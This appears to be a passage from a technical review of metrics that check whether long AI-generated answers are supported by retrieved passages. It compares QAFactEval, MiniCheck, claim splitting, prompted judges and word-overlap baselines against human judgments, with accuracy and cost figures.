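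The paper also introduces LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets in which people labelled claims, mostly from recent language models, as supported or unsupported. Every metric must use the midpoint of its own scale as the threshold, whereas the SummaC benchmark tunes a threshold for each dataset. The table gives balanced accuracy and the 2024 cost of checking all of the roughly 13,000 test claims. LFQA and ClaimVerify, two of the ten datasets, contain sentences that systems wrote from retrieved documents.

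| Checker | All ten datasets | LFQA | ClaimVerify | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 75.3 | 83.1 | 67.6 | $107 |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 74.7 | 85.2 | 74.6 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus, prompted | 74.1 | 81.6 | 69.3 | $165 |
| AlignScore | 70.4 | 84.5 | 69.6 | $0.20 |
| SummaC (maximum, then average) | 67.9 | 77.6 | 69.7 | $0.85 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5 | 80.6 | 73.2 | $1.87 |
| T5 entailment model, 11 billion parameters | 61.0 | 61.8 | 59.5 | $7.39 |

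MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. It is cheap because it uses a small model that reads the document and the sentence once and returns a single number. QAFactEval has to generate and answer a question for every noun phrase, and GPT-4 is a much larger model behind a paid service. The result for the large T5 model from the researchers behind *TRUE* shows that a larger model does not make up for unsuitable training data. On ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to questions written by experts, none of the checkers tested scored above 60%.

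### Splitting the answer into claims

A single verdict on a sentence gives no credit for the parts that are right. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model to break a text into short statements of one fact each, then checks each statement separately. RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for evaluating retrieval systems, computes its faithfulness score in the same way:

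faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

FActScore checks biographies against Wikipedia, whether or not the model had access to the article when it wrote them, so its score is closer to a measure of factuality than of faithfulness. RAGAS instead checks an answer against the passages the system retrieved.

The score depends on how finely the model splits the text. The bread answer used earlier to illustrate QAFactEval was "Yeast eats sugar and gives off oxygen. The process takes two hours." The passage supports the claim about sugar, but it gives the gas as carbon dioxide and doesn't mention how long the process takes.

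| Units | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The two sentences as written | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Yeast eats sugar / Yeast gives off oxygen / The process takes two hours | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Yeast eats sugar / Yeast gives off a gas / The gas is oxygen / The process takes two hours | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |

All three ways of dividing the answer are reasonable. An answer with many small, safe claims can therefore score better than a more concise answer with the same error. For the same reason, two RAGAS scores are hard to compare if different models split the answers.

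Claims can also lose their meaning outside the original text. "The process takes two hours" cannot be checked without knowing which process it refers to. One remedy is to rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense on its own. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to do this, which changed 57% of the sentences in the LFQA dataset, but GPT-4's average accuracy as a checker stayed the same.

Splitting sentences into claims, and counting a sentence as supported only if all of its claims were, raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, but lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4 and QAFactEval's by 1.9. It also doubled the cost of using GPT-4, to $212. Splitting quickly multiplies the number of comparisons needed. In FActScore, a biography of 110 to 150 words yields 26 to 41 facts, and checking each against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons.

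*A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) is more favourable to splitting. It cites studies of story and book summaries in which checking individual claims brought automatic scores closer to human judgments. The two findings are compatible, because splitting a long summary is very different from splitting a sentence with two to four facts. Splitting probably helps most when the alternative is a single verdict on several paragraphs. It also shows which claim failed.

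Claim-level checking remains in use for very long texts. *DeepFact* (2026) presents a claim checker for the research reports that AI agents write after many searches. On the paper's own benchmark, it was 83.4% accurate, 24.9 points ahead of the best traditional checker.

### Prompted judges

The easiest approach to set up is to give a general language model the source, the text and instructions. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, note that such a judge can explain its scores and can be switched to a new task or criterion by changing the prompt. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) gives a typical example. The prompt defines hallucination as information that the source article does not support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash have to give a reason for their judgment and copy the first unsupported words they find,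 or write "none."

FACTS Grounding, a public leaderboard from Google, is the best-documented use of such judges on long answers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each give one verdict on the whole response, and a single unsupported claim is enough to fail it. A separate check fails responses that don't properly address the request. A model's score is the share of its responses that pass both tests, averaged over the three judges. The leaderboard uses several judges because models tend to favour their own output.

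Seven prompts were tested for each judge on about 400 responses that people had labelled. Even with the prompt chosen for each judge, GPT-4o passed 32% of the unsupported responses, Claude 45% and Gemini 56%. The three judges wrongly failed 17%, 11% and 5% of the supported responses, respectively. Gemini was right 87% of the time despite its leniency, but a judge that passed everything would do about as well, because about 87% of the responses were supported.

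Errors of this size would shrink the gaps between systems on the leaderboard. If the judges' average error rates were the same for every system, a system whose responses were fully supported 85% of the time would score about 82%, and one at 60% would score about 71%. The ranking would be right, but a real gap of 25 points would appear as 11.

The prompt mattered even more than the model. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4o passed from 18% to 98% of the unsupported responses. With the strictest prompt, it also rejected 39% of the supported ones.

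### Do judges agree with people?

Malin and colleagues conclude from their review that LLM evaluators are usually the closest to human ratings. But they count almost any metric based on a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, as an LLM evaluator, including small trained entailment models like those described above. Question-based metrics have their own category. In their table of 12 summarization comparisons, LLM evaluators come first in five and question-based metrics in four. Those four results all come from the papers that introduced FEQA and QAGS, so they may overstate how well question-based metrics perform.

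The evidence from question answering looks stronger, since LLM evaluators win or tie in all five comparisons. However, these studies mostly concern short answers, and the judge is usually given a known correct answer, which makes the task easier than searching several passages for support. Malin and colleagues also report that judges too often rate text as faithful and that their scores vary with the prompt, which fits the FACTS results.

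Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) reach a much less favourable conclusion in *Real-World Summarization*, a study of hotel highlights, which are short promotional lines that a language model writes from a hotel's description and reviews. Counting the words that a highlight shares with the description gave a correlation of 0.63 with the proportion of people who saw an error. A recent entailment model reached 0.67, but an older one reached only 0.08. As judges, GPT-4o marked far too many errors and o3-mini far too few. The researchers call language models unreliable for this task and recommend simpler measures.

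The researchers tested word overlap and the judges on different tasks, so the results don't show that word overlap beats a judge. The simple measures, including word overlap, had to predict how many of about 20 people would find an error in each of 120 highlights. The judges had to mark the exact wrong words in a separate set of 496, and the researchers compared their marks with those of paid crowd workers. Only 24% of these workers passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample of the marked passages found no error in slightly over half.

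The workers hardly agreed with one another either. On the shorter hotel descriptions, the words marked by two groups of workers overlapped with an F1 of only 0.28. GPT-4o scored 0.27 against one group and 0.29 against the other, so it agreed with the workers about as well as they agreed among themselves. On longer descriptions it did worse, scoring 0.19 and 0.26, compared with 0.34 between the two groups. The task may also have been easy for word overlap, since a highlight that invents a river view will use words that the description lacks. Word overlap would work less well on a long answer that explains its passages in new words.

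The disagreement is therefore smaller than it seems. Judges can come close to human ratings, but the result for one model, prompt and task is weak evidence of how well another will do. Anyone using a judge on long answers needs to test it on labelled long answers, including enough unsupported ones to estimate how many it misses.

### The position in 2026

The FACTS project still uses prompted judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of the grounding test that keeps the original requests but replaces the judges with newer models, so the error rates above do not apply to it. Newer judges still vary widely in accuracy. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 85% accuracy on one English test of hallucination detection, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5 Mini. That benchmark also covers factual errors and mistakes by AI agents,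 so it is only a rough guide to how well these models check an answer against passages.

Some newer trained checkers do more than return a probability. *InFi-Check* (2026) describes one that supplies evidence, names the type of error and proposes a correction. The checker outperformed other models on the paper's own benchmark, where GPT-5 had difficulty telling error types apart. ClearCheck (2025) writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

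RAGTruth is a common test for detectors of this kind. It contains naturally occurring errors in question answering, summaries and descriptions of structured data, with 900 test responses for each task (*Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection*, 2026). The responses come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and early Llama models, whose mistakes may be easier to spot than those of current systems. Detectors cannot easily be ranked on RAGTruth because, as *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out, they use different training data, settings and metrics.

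*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five detectors, including a prompted judge and a trained model, under the same conditions. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT produced the errors on request, all five had an F1 above 0.8, and the trained model reached 0.996. On RAGTruth and other benchmarks of natural errors, none reached 0.7, so high scores on artificial errors are evidently a poor guide to performance on real answers. F1 was a further 0.09 to 0.23 lower for sources longer than 5,000 characters than for short ones.

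Question-based metrics were level with entailment models in 2022 but have since fallen behind. In the 2024 tests by Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, QAFactEval still tied with AlignScore on the news summaries in the SummaC benchmark, at an AUC of 82.9%. On SummEdits, which covers ten kinds of text, including sales calls and Shakespeare, QAFactEval scored 69.4% and AlignScore 80.6%. On LLM-AggreFact, QAFactEval scored 8 points lower than MiniCheck and cost nearly eight times as much to run.

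For long answers, though, the gap is smaller than in these averages. QAFactEval came within 5 points of MiniCheck on LFQA and beat GPT-4 by more than 5 points on ClaimVerify. It is a reasonable second check, but MiniCheck is the better default because it was more accurate on both datasets and is much cheaper to run.

The table below compares the main methods. Costs are for the LLM-AggreFact test set at 2024 prices. The figure for the *TRUE* model comes from the closely related T5 model. The last two rows assume that GPT-4 checks one sentence at a time, before any splitting.

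| Method | Unit scored | Model used | Cost | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | Noun phrase | Several models, 1.4 billion parameters in total | $1.87 | Marks a supported phrase wrong because its question repeats another error |
| SummaC | Sentence, against one source sentence at a time | Small entailment model | $0.85 | Rejects a claim that combines two source sentences |
| *TRUE* entailment model | Whole text | T5, 11 billion parameters | $7.39 | Misses a small error in a mostly correct text |
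| AlignScore | Sentence, against a chunk of the source | RoBERTa, 355 million parameters | $0.20 | Accepts a slightly altered name |
| MiniCheck | Sentence, against one document | Flan-T5, 770 million parameters | $0.24 | Rejects a claim that combines two documents |
| FActScore, RAGAS | Claim | Language model to split, model to check | $212 | Gives a different score when the splitting changes |
| Prompted judge | Sentence or, in FACTS Grounding, whole response | General language model | $107 | Passes unsupported text, at a rate that depends on the prompt |

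## Scoring long answers against retrieved passages, and agreement with human judges

QAFactEval takes one document and one summary. A long answer comes with several passages and a question, so anyone scoring one with QAFactEval has to decide what to use as input and how to interpret the score. Most alternative metrics require the same decisions. Two 2023 studies made these decisions differently and compared QAFactEval's scores with human judgments.

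### From an answer and its passages to a score

The simplest approach is to treat the whole answer as the summary. But QAFactEval averages over noun phrases, so each error counts for less as the answer gets longer. Suppose an answer has five sentences with four noun phrases each. The passages support nineteen of the twenty phrases, which each score 5 out of 5. The other is invented and scores 0. The average is 95 ÷ 20 = 4.75, or 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the false phrase instead contradicts the passages and LERC rates it 1, the average is 4.80, so the score is close to the maximum in both cases.

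One false phrase is also hard to distinguish from the metric's own mistakes. Even without inherited errors, QAFactEval accepted only 93% of the supported phrases in one of Kamoi and colleagues' tests. At that rate, if the mistakes are independent, an answer with twenty supported phrases would get 1.4 undeserved zeros on average, with a 77% chance of at least one. A real error would lower the expected score by just under 5 points out of 100, which is less than the standard deviation of nearly 6 points among fully supported answers of that length.

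Scoring each sentence separately makes the error easier to see. The result also depends on how many questions in the bad sentence repeat the false phrase:

| | Whole answer | Worst sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the false phrase scores 0 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| All four phrases in the sentence score 0 | 0.80 | 0 |

Inherited errors, which make QAFactEval unreliable for single phrases, are helpful here because they make a bad sentence stand out.

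A user who wants one number for the answer can average the sentence scores, which brings the dilution back, or take the lowest, as *TRUE* suggests. Taking the lowest makes false alarms more likely as answers get longer. If the metric wrongly flags one supported sentence in ten, a fully supported answer of five sentences has a 41% chance of at least one false flag, and one of ten sentences has a 65% chance.

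*Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) compared these options on summaries of chat conversations, using a language model as the judge. When the judge gave one rating to the whole summary, the correlation with human ratings was 0.16. Rating each point separately and averaging the results raised it to 0.47, while taking the lowest rating gave 0.41. A different scoring method, based on the judge's confidence in its verdicts, gave 0.58 for the average and 0.57 for the lowest score. The human ratings were themselves averages over points, which favours metrics that also average, but the gap between 0.16 and 0.47 is large.

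Retrieved passages can be joined into one text before scoring, which lets a claim draw on more than one passage. But the joined text may also contain more wrong answers to a vague question. If one passage gives the rising time for bread and another the rising time for pizza dough, "How long does the process take?" has two answers, and QAFactEval returns only one. A model with a length limit may also cut off the end of the joined text, and claims that depend on the missing part will then look unsupported.

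The alternative is to check each sentence against every passage and keep the best score. This fails when a sentence combines facts from two passages, and it gives an unsupported sentence more chances to pass. If a checker wrongly accepts 5% of unsupported sentences when it compares them with a single passage, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept 19% with four passages and 40% with ten. Joining the passages is probably better when the evidence is short. Both 2023 studies used evidence from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and write answers from what it found. In one of the studies, the evidence for each question was three or four excerpts of about 100 words each.

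Splitting an answer into sentences can separate pronouns from what they refer to. For example, "It takes two hours" produces the question "How long does it take?", which almost any passage that mentions a duration could answer. One remedy is to include the preceding sentences in the metric's input and count only the questions about the current sentence. This takes less work than rewriting every sentence to stand alone.

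The user's question is harder to handle because QAFactEval doesn't take it as input. If someone asks "Does your body absorb all blood clots?" and the answer begins "No," that word contains no noun phrase to ask about, so QAFactEval doesn't check the most important word in the answer. Turning the question and answer into a statement, "The body does not absorb all blood clots," would fix this, but it requires another model, which may make mistakes. Putting the question in front of the answer is riskier because the question's noun phrases would enter the average, and any that match the passages would raise the score of every answer, good or bad.

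Labeling sentences as supported or unsupported requires a threshold, and the best value varies widely between models. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried eleven thresholds between 0.01 and 0.7 on four entailment models, and the best values were 0.03, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The lowest was for T5-11B, the large entailment model from *TRUE*. At that threshold, a sentence counted as supported if T5-11B gave it more than a 3% probability of following from any one sentence in the documents.

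This may partly explain why a closely related T5 model did so badly on the long answers in LLM-AggreFact, where every metric's threshold was set at the midpoint of its scale. With a threshold of 0.03, T5 was the best metric that Chen and colleagues tried.

### Choosing the better of two answers

Comparing two answers to the same question avoids the need for a threshold. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song, Iyyer and Choi scored both answers in each pair and counted how often the higher score went to the answer a person had preferred. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.50. QAFactEval needs evidence documents, so they could test it only on comparisons OpenAI had collected for WebGPT, where each answer came with its sources. They gave the metric the whole answer.

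The table shows accuracy on four sets of WebGPT comparisons. Three sets compare a model's answer with one from a person who had also searched the web, and the fourth compares answers from models.

| Metric | Factuality (149 pairs) | Overall, person against model (637) | Overall, two models (1,923) | Coherence (496) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Longformer, with evidence | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
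| Longformer, without evidence | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| RankGen | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Choose the longer answer | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| ROUGE | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

RankGen measures how well an answer fits the question. Xu and colleagues trained Longformer, a fairly small language model for long texts, on thousands of WebGPT comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer overall.

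QAFactEval had the highest accuracy on factuality of all the metrics they tried, without any training on long answers. But 149 pairs is a small sample. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 149) ≈ 0.07

so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.76. That is clearly better than guessing. It is not clearly better than the Longformer with evidence, since the difference between 0.69 and 0.65 is only six pairs. Because both metrics judged the same pairs, a lead of six would be statistically significant only if they disagreed on fewer than ten of the 149, which is unlikely for two such different methods.

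QAFactEval can compare answers in several ways, and Xu and colleagues reported the LERC version because it had done better in initial experiments. This choice may also make 0.69 slightly optimistic, depending on which data they used for those experiments.

The Longformer's results also show that a trained metric may make little use of the evidence. Giving it the documents raised its accuracy on factuality by only 0.02, or about three pairs. It had learned to predict overall preference, and much of what it learned evidently came from the question and answer alone.

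Xu and colleagues point out that the annotators were not experts and generally judged factuality by looking for support in the documents. OpenAI's instructions told them to judge whether the answer followed from the evidence and to look out for unsupported claims. One annotator preferred an answer about chemistry because the other called pi bonds the weakest kind, "which its sources don't state." The result is therefore good evidence that QAFactEval can detect whether sources support a long answer, but much weaker evidence that it can detect whether the answer is true.

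QAFactEval agreed with people's overall preferences at or just above chance. People prefer answers for many reasons besides whether the retrieved passages support them, so this result does not show that the metric failed. In the same study, domain experts often based their choices on completeness, which QAFactEval does not measure.

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) found a similar pattern in *LFQA-HP-1M*. They fitted a simple statistical model that uses automatic scores for nine qualities to predict which of two long answers people prefer. Coherence had a weight of 0.59 and completeness 0.41, but factuality only 0.05. A noisy factuality score would also get a low weight, so people may care about factuality more than this suggests. Still, a metric could measure faithfulness very well and agree with overall preferences only slightly more often than chance.

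### Finding the unsupported sentences

Chen and colleagues built SALAD to identify which sentences in a long answer are wrong, which you can't tell from a choice between two answers. The dataset contains about 12,000 human judgments on roughly 4,000 sentences.

They took 100 questions from ELI5 and collected answers in six settings. WebGPT answered from documents it had found. GPT-3.5 answered from WebGPT's documents, from documents people had found, and without documents. Alpaca, a small open model, answered from WebGPT's documents and without any. When a model had no documents, the annotators checked its answer against WebGPT's documents.

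Three crowd workers labelled each sentence as supported, partially supported or not supported. If there was any support, they also picked out the smallest set of document sentences that provided it, and for partial support they highlighted the unsupported words. Chen and colleagues used the majority label and discarded the 3.4% of cases without one. Agreement was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

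To test automatic metrics, they merged "partially supported" with "not supported" and treated each answer sentence as a summary of the documents. The table gives F1 and plain accuracy, averaged over the six settings.

| Method | F1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the more common label | 0 | 78.3 |
| RoBERTa entailment model, sentence pairs | 49.2 | 72.8 |
| QAFactEval | 54.0 | 75.7 |
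| ALBERT entailment model | 54.1 | 80.2 |
| T5-11B entailment model | 60.1 | 82.6 |
| One person compared with another | 71.2 | 88.6 |

QAFactEval is less accurate than a method that ignores the text and always gives the more common label, but that method has an F1 of 0 because it finds none of the sentences it is supposed to detect. Chen and colleagues chose each threshold on the same data they used to test the metrics, because the dataset was too small to set some aside. All the automatic scores are therefore somewhat inflated.

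The human F1 is not quite comparable with the others. In the two settings without documents, the human scores must refer to detecting unsupported sentences, and the metrics' scores to detecting supported ones. About 78% of sentences there were unsupported, so always guessing "unsupported" would give an F1 of about 88 for detecting unsupported sentences, but the paper reports 0. The human scores, 89.2 and 88.0, are possible only for detecting unsupported sentences. In the four settings with documents, where every score has the same meaning, the average F1 is about 62 for people, 59 for T5 and 53 for QAFactEval, so T5 was closer to human performance than the overall averages suggest. The comparison also favours the metrics slightly, because it measures them against a majority label and each person against another individual.

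Those four settings are also closest to how people would use a metric in practice. The published F1, accuracy and number of sentences are enough to work out how many unsupported sentences each metric caught and how many supported ones it wrongly flagged:

| Answers from | Unsupported sentences | QAFactEval: caught | QAFactEval: false alarms | T5: caught | T5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
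| WebGPT, its own documents | 33 of 649 | 21 | 59 | 18 | 42 |
| GPT-3.5, WebGPT's documents | 100 of 659 | 73 | 92 | 66 | 89 |
| GPT-3.5, documents found by people | 176 of 661 | 130 | 317 | 130 | 94 |
| Alpaca, WebGPT's documents | 212 of 545 | 157 | 43 | 159 | 31 |

QAFactEval and T5 were nearly equal in three of the four settings. Across these settings combined, QAFactEval caught 73% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flagged 13% of the supported ones, compared with 70% and 11% for T5. QAFactEval's balanced accuracy was between 77% and 81%. QAFactEval did slightly better than T5 on the answers from WebGPT and from GPT-3.5 with WebGPT's documents.

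Most of QAFactEval's disadvantage comes from the setting where GPT-3.5 used documents found by people. Its accuracy fell to 45.1% in that setting. It caught the same number of unsupported sentences as T5 but wrongly flagged 317 of the 485 supported ones. Its F1 of 41.7 is about what it would have got by flagging every sentence.

The cause is unclear. When the same model answered the same questions from WebGPT's documents, QAFactEval wrongly flagged only 16% of the supported sentences. The documents found by people were shorter, with about 309 words per question compared with 388 for WebGPT's. In a sample of 20 questions, they contained enough information to answer only half, compared with 85% for WebGPT's. But T5 worked on these documents, so it was possible to check answers against them. Perhaps the threshold was unsuitable for them, or something went wrong when the metric processed them.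 In either case, a metric and threshold that work on one source of documents may fail on another, even when the questions and the model stay the same.

The counts also show that a flag is less likely to be correct when a system makes fewer unsupported statements. QAFactEval was right 79% of the time when it flagged a sentence by Alpaca, but only 26% of the time for WebGPT, which made so few unsupported statements that false alarms outnumbered them.

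Ranking systems is easier than finding individual errors. On answers written from WebGPT's documents, QAFactEval flagged 12% of sentences by WebGPT, 25% by GPT-3.5 and 37% by Alpaca. The true proportions were 5%, 15% and 39%, so it ranked the systems correctly despite the error in each figure. However, when the documents came from people, QAFactEval flagged 68% of GPT-3.5's sentences. Comparing that with Alpaca's 37% would have made GPT-3.5 look far less faithful. Rankings are therefore safest when every system has used the same documents.

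### When counting words is enough

Given how complicated these metrics are, it is reasonable to ask how well a very simple one would do. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, tested one called K-Precision:

K-Precision = words in the answer that also appear in the passage ÷ all words in the answer

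The bread answer from earlier was "Yeast eats sugar and gives off oxygen. The process takes two hours." Six of its twelve words appear in the passage ("yeast," "eats," "sugar," "gives," "off" and "the"), so the answer scores 0.50.

Graduate students labelled responses from four models as fully, partially or not at all supported by a passage presumed relevant. After removing cases where the passage proved irrelevant, Adlakha and colleagues had 544 responses, about 85% of them fully supported. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each metric and the human labels, counting partial support as unsupported. This correlation compares rankings and equals 1 when they match perfectly.

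| Metric | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.55 |
| K-Precision | 0.50 |
| K-Precision without words from the question | 0.44 |
| Q², a question-based metric | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.24 |
| FaithCritic, a trained hallucination detector | 0.11 |
| K-F1, which also rewards repeating more of the passage | −0.10 |

K-Precision came close to GPT-4 and did much better than GPT-3.5. The comparison may understate K-Precision's performance, because GPT-4 gave yes-or-no verdicts, which could in principle match the labels perfectly. A metric that gives every response a different score cannot correlate perfectly with yes-or-no labels. With 85% of responses sharing one label, its maximum correlation is about 0.61. Ties raise this limit, and K-Precision probably had many ties at 1, but it was still at a slight disadvantage.

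K-F1 did badly because it penalizes an answer for leaving out parts of the passage, which any concise answer has to do. Removing words that also appear in the question keeps an answer from getting credit for repeating them, but it made K-Precision worse. A short answer may have few words left, so each one has more influence on the score.

Adlakha and colleagues did not test QAFactEval. Q², the nearest equivalent in their study, did surprisingly poorly, given that it was nearly as good as the best entailment models in *TRUE*. The type of response may partly explain this. Asked when pencil makers replaced lead with graphite, Flan-T5, one of the four models, answered only "1835," although the passage said that pencils had never contained lead. A question generator can form few useful questions from a bare year, because the year's meaning depends on the user's question. K-Precision only checks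 whether "1835" appears in the passage.

These results probably do not carry over fully to long answers. The datasets mostly contained short factual questions, and each model had the right passage, so a faithful response could reuse much of its wording. K-Precision would also give a perfect score to a false sentence made entirely from words in the passage. It is most useful as a baseline, because a metric that needs more computation is hard to justify if it cannot beat K-Precision on a sample of labelled answers.

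### Studies from 2025 and 2026

WebGPT, Alpaca and the GPT-3.5 model in SALAD have long been superseded, so the 2023 results are only a rough guide to current systems. Newer models may make fewer unsupported statements, in which case each flag would be more likely to be a false alarm, and their errors may be more subtle. QAFactEval did about as well on the long answers in *MiniCheck* as in most of the SALAD settings, but those answers came from systems of about the same period.

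Several larger studies of long answers have appeared since. They cover newer judges, but they mostly measure something other than support in retrieved passages.

In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2024) had experts compare pairs of answers in English and Chinese, using a reference answer to decide which was more informative and complete or to declare a tie. The conference version, published in 2026, has 7,649 comparisons and tests 17 metrics, none of which performed as well as people. In the fuller results, o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, agreed with the experts 60.9% of the time, GPT-4o 57.5% and ROUGE 52.6%. In a separate test, GPT-5 agreed with them 62.5% of the time.

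The judges were particularly weak at recognizing ties. GPT-4o recognized only 9% of the English ties and 15% of the Chinese ones, and no other model in the comparison did better. Fan and colleagues found that the judges' most common errors were failing to identify the key points in an answer and failing to penalize irrelevant or incorrect details.

The pairs in *LFQA-E* are deliberately close, so low accuracy is expected. But newer judges also scored only about 70% on the older, easier comparisons that Xu and colleagues had collected from experts in 2023 (70.0% for GPT-4o and 68.9% for GPT-5). In the 2023 study, choosing the longer answer was right 68% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 80% of the time. The two studies may not have used exactly the same pairs, but much stronger judges seem to be little better than old ones at predicting which long answer an expert will prefer.

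Jahan and colleagues found a similar limit on a sample of their 1.3 million human preferences, most of which came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout each picked the preferred answer 68% or 69% of the time, and the simple model based on nine scores did so 68% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement must come from the voters, who do not all want the same thing from an answer.

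Rating single answers for specific qualities gives better results, at least on some datasets. Xian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, collected human ratings of correctness and informativeness for 2,079 answers from seven models. On ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with the human ratings, which rose to 0.55 with more detailed instructions. The correlation for ROUGE-L was 0.11. On WikiEval, a set of factual questions based on Wikipedia pages, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.51 for the language-model judge with simple instructions and 0.49 with detailed ones. Xian and colleagues suggest that word overlap works on WikiEval because its questions have more definite answers.

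Another option is to combine metrics. In the metric-fusion study described earlier, Malin and colleagues trained a model to weight several kinds of metric, including language-model judges, word overlap and comparisons of the relationships that two texts describe. For long answers to questions from Natural Questions, the combination had a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings, compared with 0.66 for the best single metric.

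This gain is uncertain because the study had only 100 human judgments for question answering, and the combined metric was scored on a held-out part of them. Even with all 100, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.80 would run from about 0.71 to 0.86. The gains were also tiny for short answers (0.815 to 0.820) and for dialogue summaries (0.578 to 0.581). *TRUE* provides better evidence for combining metrics, because averaging three of them helped on much larger datasets. Malin and colleagues measured "faithfulness" as agreement with a known correct answer, which is not available for a new question.

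None of these four studies shows how often a metric will catch an unsupported sentence from a current system, so a user has to measure that directly. The main obstacle is the number of labels needed. If the true catch rate is about 73%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 76 unsupported sentences. Finding that many means labelling roughly 200 sentences from a system like Alpaca, or about 1,500 from one like WebGPT, where only one sentence in twenty is unsupported. SALAD has just 33 unsupported sentences from WebGPT, so QAFactEval's 64% catch rate on them has a margin of error of about 16 points.

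## Telling invention apart from outside knowledge

Even a metric that caught every unsupported sentence would not show which ones were false. Some would be inventions, and others would be outside knowledge, meaning content from the model's training rather than the retrieved passages. Much of that outside knowledge may be true. A faithfulness score alone cannot distinguish it from invention, because the passages contain neither.

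Take the invented passage about bread again, in which yeast eats the sugar in dough and gives off only carbon dioxide. Suppose a system answers: "Yeast eats sugar. Yeast is a fungus. Yeast dies at 20 °C. Yeast gives off oxygen." With plausible questions and LERC ratings in round numbers, QAFactEval might score the four sentences like this:

| Sentence | True? | Passage | Answers found in the passage | Score out of 5 |
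|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast eats sugar. | Yes | Supports it | "yeast," "sugar" | 5 |
| Yeast is a fungus. | Yes | Silent | none, none | 0 |
| Yeast dies at 20 °C. | No | Silent | none, none | 0 |
| Yeast gives off oxygen. | No | Contradicts it | none, "carbon dioxide" | 0.5 |

Yeast is a fungus, and it thrives at 20 °C, about room temperature. Both sentences score 0. If the model had written 60 °C, which is roughly right, the answer would be better but score the same. The contradiction about oxygen scores slightly higher than the true statement about fungi because of the quirk in LERC's raw scale described earlier.

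### What QAFactEval's parts can separate

QAFactEval's results for individual questions could be used to label errors as intrinsic or extrinsic, in addition to the average score. A poorly matched answer suggests that the passages conflict with a phrase (an intrinsic error), while a question with no answer suggests that they do not cover it (an extrinsic error).

This use is inferred from how the components work and has not been validated. Fabbri and colleagues tested the overall score, and the labels will probably contain mistakes. The question "What gives off oxygen?" has no answer in the passage, although the sentence it comes from contradicts the passage. In the story about Twisted Sister, Electra-large found no answer for a phrase that the source did support. False conflicts are also likely when there are several passages. If an answer gives a rising time for bread and the only time in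 the passages is for pizza dough, the metric may report a conflict even though the passages give no time for bread. A sensible rule would be to treat a sentence as conflicting if any of its questions gets a poorly matched answer, and then have a person read it.

The gain would be limited even if the labels were perfect. When Fadeeva and colleagues labelled the claims in their long answers, fewer than 5% contradicted the passages, while about 63% of the small Llama model's claims were unsupported. More than nine in ten of its unsupported claims were therefore absent from the passages rather than contradicted by them. That group includes both the fungus claim and the 20 °C claim, and QAFactEval cannot divide it further.

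### Should outside knowledge count as an error?

One reason to count true but unsupported statements as hallucinations is that a reader can't confirm them from the passages and has to look elsewhere. True additions can also make false ones more convincing. *Groundedness in Retrieval-augmented Long-form Generation* (Stolfo, 2024) quotes an answer about Brazil's World Cup wins from Falcon 180B, a large open model. The answer correctly gives five wins and lists all five years, but then says that Germany has won as many times, when it has won four. A reader who recognized the years would have little reason to doubt the claim about Germany.

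A strict rule is also easier to apply. Annotators only need to compare the answer with a few passages, whereas judging truth may take expertise or a long search. People also often use retrieval because the model's own knowledge is out of date or does not cover their documents.

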